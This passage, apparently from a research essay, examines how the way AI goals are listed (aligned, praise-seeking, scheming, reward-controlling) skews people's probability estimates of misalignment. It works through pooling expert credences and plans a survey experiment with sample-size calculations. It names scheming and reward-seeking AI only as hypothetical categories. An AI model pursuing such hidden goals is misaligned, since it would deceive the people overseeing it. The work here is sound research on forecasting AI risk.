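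Suppose Ann and Ben have different lists of AI goals. Ann gives 80% to "aligned", 12% to "wants praise" and 8% to "misaligned in some other way". Ben gives 60% to "aligned", 25% to "schemer" and 15% to "misaligned but not a schemer". We can't match their lists line by line, since a schemer might want praise in the long run. But we can compare their totals for misalignment, which are 20% for Ann and 40% for Ben.

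The idea is easiest to see by counting imaginary cases, which is simpler than Bordley's calculation. Suppose the client starts with a 10% credence in misalignment and thinks that half of misaligned systems want praise and half are schemers. She treats her own opinion, Ann's and Ben's as ten observed systems each. Her opinion then contributes 1 misaligned system, Ann's 2 and Ben's 4, for a total of 7 out of 30, or about 23%.

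She can learn about praise only from Ann. Her own misaligned system counts as half a praise-seeker and Ann's two count as 1.2, so she estimates that 1.7 out of 3, or 57%, want praise. She can learn about scheming only from Ben, and her estimate there is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Her overall credences are therefore about 13% for a misaligned AI that wants praise and 14% for a schemer. She reached these figures without anyone estimating how many schemers want praise, which the client still doesn't know.

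Experts may also skip questions or give probabilities that don't add up. *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* offers a method for those cases that is nearly as simple as averaging.

Combining opinions in these ways doesn't remove the partition dependence in each opinion. If the experts who reported 41% and 20% both have a latent credence of 20%, their reports still average 30.5%, and the client will think they disagree. She should correct each total for the list the expert used before she combines them, or at least record how many items each expert put on each side.

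### An experiment on misalignment

A fairly simple experiment could show whether lists of AI goals affect people as lists of business schools do. Participants would consider one future system, such as the most capable AI in public use at the end of 2030, and assume that it has a main goal. Everyone would first read the same six descriptions, which together cover every main goal:

- it wants its users' praise;
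- it wants control of its own reward;
- it has some other main goal that its designers would not want;
- it wants to follow its designers' instructions;
- it wants to help its users within its designers' rules;
- it has some other main goal that its designers would want.

Each person would then see one list, assigned at random, and divide 100% among its items. Some lists would show the three unwanted goals on separate lines, while others would combine them as "any of the three goals its designers would not want". The aligned goals would be separated or combined in the same way. Because everyone would have read all six descriptions, a difference between groups is unlikely to arise because one group had never heard of a goal. Participants should be told that a computer chose their list at random, so that they don't take it as a hint.

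The table shows the average total for misalignment that each model predicts if people's latent credence is 20% and the goals on each side are equally likely. The first three models use the same illustrative values as before. The last column assumes that people misjudge 15% of remembered cases and rescale their estimates to add up to 100%.

| Misaligned / aligned items | Equal share | Mixture | Power | Sampling | Recall error |
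|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 50% | 29% | 27% | 29% | 29% |
| 3 / 1 | 75% | 36.5% | 35% | 44% | 45% |
| 1 / 3 | 25% | 21.5% | 21% | 22% | 22% |
| 3 / 3 | 50% | 29% | 27% | 36% | 37% |

People with coherent credences would give 20% in every row. Without a specific formula, support theory predicts only that splitting misalignment raises its total probability and that splitting alignment lowers that total.

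The main comparison is between the group with three misaligned items and one aligned item and the group with one misaligned item and three aligned ones. A study planned around the 2003 effect of 0.55 would have only about 70 people per group. That is probably too few, because the median effect in the 2025 replication was 0.25. A 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 at the usual 5% level requires about 340 people per group, so 350 per group and 1,400 in total would be reasonable. Detecting an effect of 0.15 would require over 900 per group.

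We can check the planned effect against how much wording changed the average answers in 2025. On the hottest-day question, the wording changed the equal share by 36 points and the average answer by 5, or about 15% as much. For the other four questions, this percentage ranges from 4% for the stock to 47% for the weekday, and 15% is again the median. The two lists in the main comparison have equal shares 50 points apart, so 15% would mean a gap of 7.5 points between the average answers. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, roughly as they did in 2025, that gap is an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The true effect could well be larger, because people would see an explicit list instead of a change in wording.

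With 350 people per group, the experiment could also show whether a longer balanced list raises the total, as the sampling and recall models predict, but it couldn't distinguish those two models from each other. Distinguishing the mixture model from the power model would take about 3,300 people per group, because their predictions differ by only two points. The earlier test with staples could do it with about 525 people in each of two groups, one given the two-item list and a new one whose list gives staples its own line. The mixture and power models' predictions for the rise between those lists differ by five points. Everyone would have to read a description of the staples goal first.

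Volunteers recruited online would show whether the effect exists for AI goals, but not how strongly it affects people who study AI. The latest AI Impacts survey of researchers had enough responses for four groups of 395. The list should come before any other question about risk, so that earlier answers don't influence the responses to it. Participants could then see a second list, to test the correction for partition dependence. If the correction works, the corrected averages should be about the same in all four groups.

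Finding no difference would also be informative. If the two groups in the main comparison gave the same average total, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would extend about 4 points either way. Under the mixture model, equal shares would then get at most about 7% of the weight in people's answers, far less than the 30% assumed in most of the examples here.
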